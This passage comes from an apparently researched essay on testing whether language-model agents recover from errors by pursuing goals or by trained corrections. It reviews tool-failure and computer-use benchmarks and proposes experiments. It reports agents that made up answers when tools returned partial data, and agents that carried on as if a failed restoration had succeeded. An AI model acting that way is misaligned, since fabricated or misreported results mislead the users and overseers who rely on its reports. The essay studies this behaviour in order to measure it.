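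This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that light fine-tuning could not teach their models to correct mistakes. Both studies used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a network and leaves the original weights unchanged. The results probably differ because of the models' earlier training. Ye and colleagues' models had been trained only on flawless solutions, whereas Llama had been trained on a wide range of ordinary text. The effect of "Wait" suggests that Llama could already make many of the corrections and needed only a cue.

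A model that pursued the correct answer should fix an error whoever made it, so the blind spot is some evidence that correction depends on a cue unrelated to the goal. But the two conditions also differ in that a user's message calls for a reply, while the model's own wrong answer may look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the error's apparent author from that of its place in the conversation. The 64.5% figure also describes inserted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8%, which is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch.

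### Practice with broken tools

Developers also train agents on failures injected into their tools. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 rewrite records of tool use, adding a suitable recovery at the point of failure. They fine-tuned models on more than 50,000 of the rewritten records. When a tool fails during use, their system also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and carries out the recovery stored with it. This lookup works like the copier in the grid example, but it matches error messages instead of positions.

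With a Gemma model of 12 billion parameters, the full system recovered from 89.7% of failures, compared with 23.8% for the original model. Without the look-up, the rate was 61.4%, so stored corrections can raise recovery considerably. Vuddanti and colleagues report similar success on errors missing from the stored list, but the rates they give for those errors match their main results, so it is unclear how well the system handles new errors. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the results.

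In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks for a simulated shop and controlled which response a failure required. In some episodes, the failures were temporary and trying again could work. In others, one tool stayed blocked and the agent had to use an equivalent. In the rest, every route was blocked, so the right response was to stop and pass the problem on. The reward depended on completing the task, with partial credit for correct actions, and fell to zero if the agent made the same call four or more times.

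On new tasks with injected failures, the small trained model (4 billion parameters) succeeded in 26.4% of cases, up from 20.1%. Giving the untrained model written guidance about which tools to retry or replace helped more, raising success to 36.9%. The training carried over weakly to other domains, adding 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate test of tool use, with no clear difference on telecom tasks. Narrow trained corrections would produce this pattern, but each model had only one training run, and the small model may have lacked the skills that the other domains required.

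Episodes that require different responses are closer to discriminating states than ordinary tool failures are, but a fixed rule could still handle many of them. The software never caused more than two temporary failures in a row on the same tool, so an agent could try each tool up to three times, then switch, and stop when it ran out of tools. This rule would handle every failure that produced an error message, and it would not depend on what the customer wanted.

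The recovery may come from the software around the model rather than from the model itself. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes several software frameworks that respond to tool failures automatically. For example, a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what to change. An experimenter should switch such features off, or at least log what they do.

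### Computer-use agents driven off course

The test most like pushing a robot is ReTrace, which Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, built for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They wanted to know whether an agent can undo its own mistakes, since a wrong click can overwrite a file or change a setting, and restarting a real computer from scratch is often impossible. The test works as follows:

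1. The agent completes a task, such as formatting a slide. The software replays its recorded actions three times and keeps the run only if all three replays succeed.
2. The software returns to a point partway through the run, which becomes the target state.
3. A copy of the same model, instructed to go wrong, takes an action that leads away from the task. In a longer version of the test, it can take up to five.
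4. The agent then has a limited number of steps to recover.
5. The recovery counts as a success if the screen matches the target state almost exactly and the remaining actions from the original run, replayed from there, complete the task.

Replaying the remaining actions catches hidden damage, such as a changed file that doesn't show on the screen.

Bang and colleagues compared two conditions. In the unprompted condition, the agent carried on with the user's original instruction. In the prompted condition, they told the agent that an error had occurred, asked it to return to the target state and gave it a screenshot of that state. The table gives unprompted success rates on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a Linux desktop, averaged over three samples of test cases.

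| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 5 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

In the main experiments, EvoCUA-32B's average success rate was below 1% when it wasn't asked to recover. Explicitly asking agents to recover raised success by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the agents and the two operating systems tested. Bang and colleagues conclude that current agents have a latent ability to recover but fail to use it during ordinary tasks. However, the explicit request also told the agent that something had gone wrong and showed it where to go, so the gain doesn't come only from using a latent ability.

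The test measures return to an earlier state, which isn't the same as reaching the goal. Suppose an agent has a folder open and is about to rename a file when the disturbance closes the window. The agent could rename the file by typing a command in a terminal. The user would get what she asked for, but the agent would fail the test because it didn't reopen the folder. In the bent-path example, this is like failing a robot for going straight to the cup instead of returning to the path.

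The table may show this effect. Three of the five agents did worse the more steps they had. Bang and colleagues conclude that extra steps don't solve the agents' difficulties with recovery. But an agent with ten steps might correct the error and then continue the task past the target state, so the low scores are weak evidence against goal pursuit. To test for goal pursuit, the experimenter would let each agent continue until it stopped and check whether it had completed the task.

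EvoCUA was better than Qwen at ordinary tasks but much worse at restoring earlier states. Without recovery attempts, EvoCUA completed about 55% of OSWorld tasks and Qwen about 39%. When Bang and colleagues added a recovery procedure to the agents' normal work, Qwen's success rate rose to about 42% and EvoCUA's fell to about 52%. These changes are small compared with the variation between runs, but a failed restoration can plausibly make matters worse. In some cases, the agent carried on as if it had returned to the target state when it hadn't.

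### Does training on successful runs weaken recovery?

EvoCUA and UI-TARS, which were trained specifically to operate computers, gained less from explicit requests than the three general-purpose models did. Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on runs that only move forward to completion may weaken a model's ability to go back. They didn't train any models to test this hypothesis.

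This result fits what happened with behaviour cloning, where robots trained on clean demonstrations couldn't correct their own drift. But the agents in ReTrace differ in size, original model and training method, any of which could explain the gap. The two specialized agents also differ greatly from each other: across several settings on the short OSWorld test, UI-TARS succeeded in 27–32% of prompted recoveries and EvoCUA in 0–4%. On Windows, EvoCUA succeeded in 14–20%. A general loss of the ability to go back doesn't easily explain such a large difference between operating systems.

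A direct test would fine-tune copies of one general-purpose model for the same number of steps, some only on successful runs and others on runs that also include mistakes and recoveries. If the hypothesis is right, only the first group should become worse than the original model at restoring states.

### An unknown trained range

An experimenter working with robots can often describe the disturbances used in training or collect the data herself. Developers of the leading language models generally don't publish their training data, and many models with downloadable weights also come without it. Text about computers is full of failed commands and the steps that fixed them, so language models have almost certainly been trained on common failures.

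This removes most of the evidence that a recovery could provide. In the earlier calculation for robots with undisclosed data, the experimenter thought there was an even chance that the disturbance was familiar. If she is instead 90% sure that it was familiar, and the other probabilities stay the same, a recovery favours goal pursuit by less than 1.1 to 1.

Even a published dataset may not show which failures a model met in training. Tsui counted a few words that signal a correction, but an agent can also correct a mistake by running a different command without comment. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on attempts it generates itself, just as the walking robot Laikago practised steadying itself after its own random movements. Outsiders can't check which failures occurred in those attempts unless the developer keeps and releases records of them.

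### A goal in the prompt

A change of goal is also harder to interpret. A robot that turns towards a moved cup has to find the new target itself, but a user usually states a language-model agent's goal in words. The instruction normally stays in the text that the model reads at every step, so the agent doesn't have to remember its goal through a disturbance. If the agent changes course when the user changes the instruction, it may, like the XLand agent, only be using a learned set of reactions for each kind of request.

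The prompt can supply the corrections as well. In Bench2Robust, for example, the written guidance told the agent which tools could replace one another. When a user asks an agent to return to an earlier state, as in ReTrace's prompted condition, returning becomes the goal. Success then shows that the agent can follow the request, but not that it would have corrected the error to finish the original task. Looking inside the network has not settled the question either, since changing one layer at a time never altered the language model's actions in Arghal and colleagues' grid worlds.

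### Which perturbations remain informative?

The most useful tests keep the failure the same and change what the goal requires. Suppose an agent has to save a report in a shared folder, and the computer denies it permission. In one version of the test, the user has written that she needs to read the report today. In the other, the user has written that the auditors look only in that folder. Saving the report elsewhere and telling the user where it is would be enough in the first version but not in the second. An agent that responds only to the error message should do the same thing in both.

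| Perturbation | If the agent has only trained corrections | If the agent pursues the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Same error, but another folder is acceptable to only one user | Responds to both in the same way | Uses another folder only where that meets the need |
| After the error, the user says that nobody needs the report any more | Keeps trying to save it | Stops |
| The usual tool stays blocked, and an unfamiliar one can do the job | Repeats a usual fix | Learns to use the unfamiliar tool |
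| A tool returns incomplete data without an error message | Carries on as if nothing had happened | Checks the data if the gap affects the result |

Cancelling the report is a version of outcome devaluation. This is much easier to arrange with a language-model agent than with a robot because a sentence can change the outcome's value without retraining. The sentence shouldn't say "stop" or mention the failed save, because the agent could then pass the test by obeying a direct command.

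The experimenter can invent the unfamiliar tool, give it arbitrary rules and write a manual for it, so that no training text contains the particular fix. The agent may still have learned a general habit of reading the manual after an error. She can control for this by giving some agents a task for which the new tool is useless and checking whether they choose it anyway.

Failures without an error message are informative because many trained corrections probably depend on the message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) injected nine types of fault into the tools of four agents. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of cases and confidently stated a wrong answer in 6–26%. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused a request, the agents tended to admit failure, but when it returned partial data, they made up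 an answer in as many as 38% of runs. An experimenter who checked only whether the agent had produced an answer that looked finished would have counted these made-up answers as recoveries.

A made-up answer doesn't prove that the agent lacked the goal, because the agent may not have noticed that data was missing. The experimenter should test its ability to notice missing data separately, just as they would test a robot's ability to reach a moved cup. For instance, they could show the agent the same data in a user's message and ask whether anything is missing. If the agent spots the gap there but ignores it during the task, lack of skill is a much less likely explanation.

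Researchers who want to know the trained range exactly can train small models from scratch, as Ye and colleagues did. They could then repeat the four-group experiment proposed for robots, with inserted mistakes in place of noise and varied questions in place of varied cup positions. The results might not apply to large commercial models, but they would show which of these tests a model can pass with trained corrections alone.
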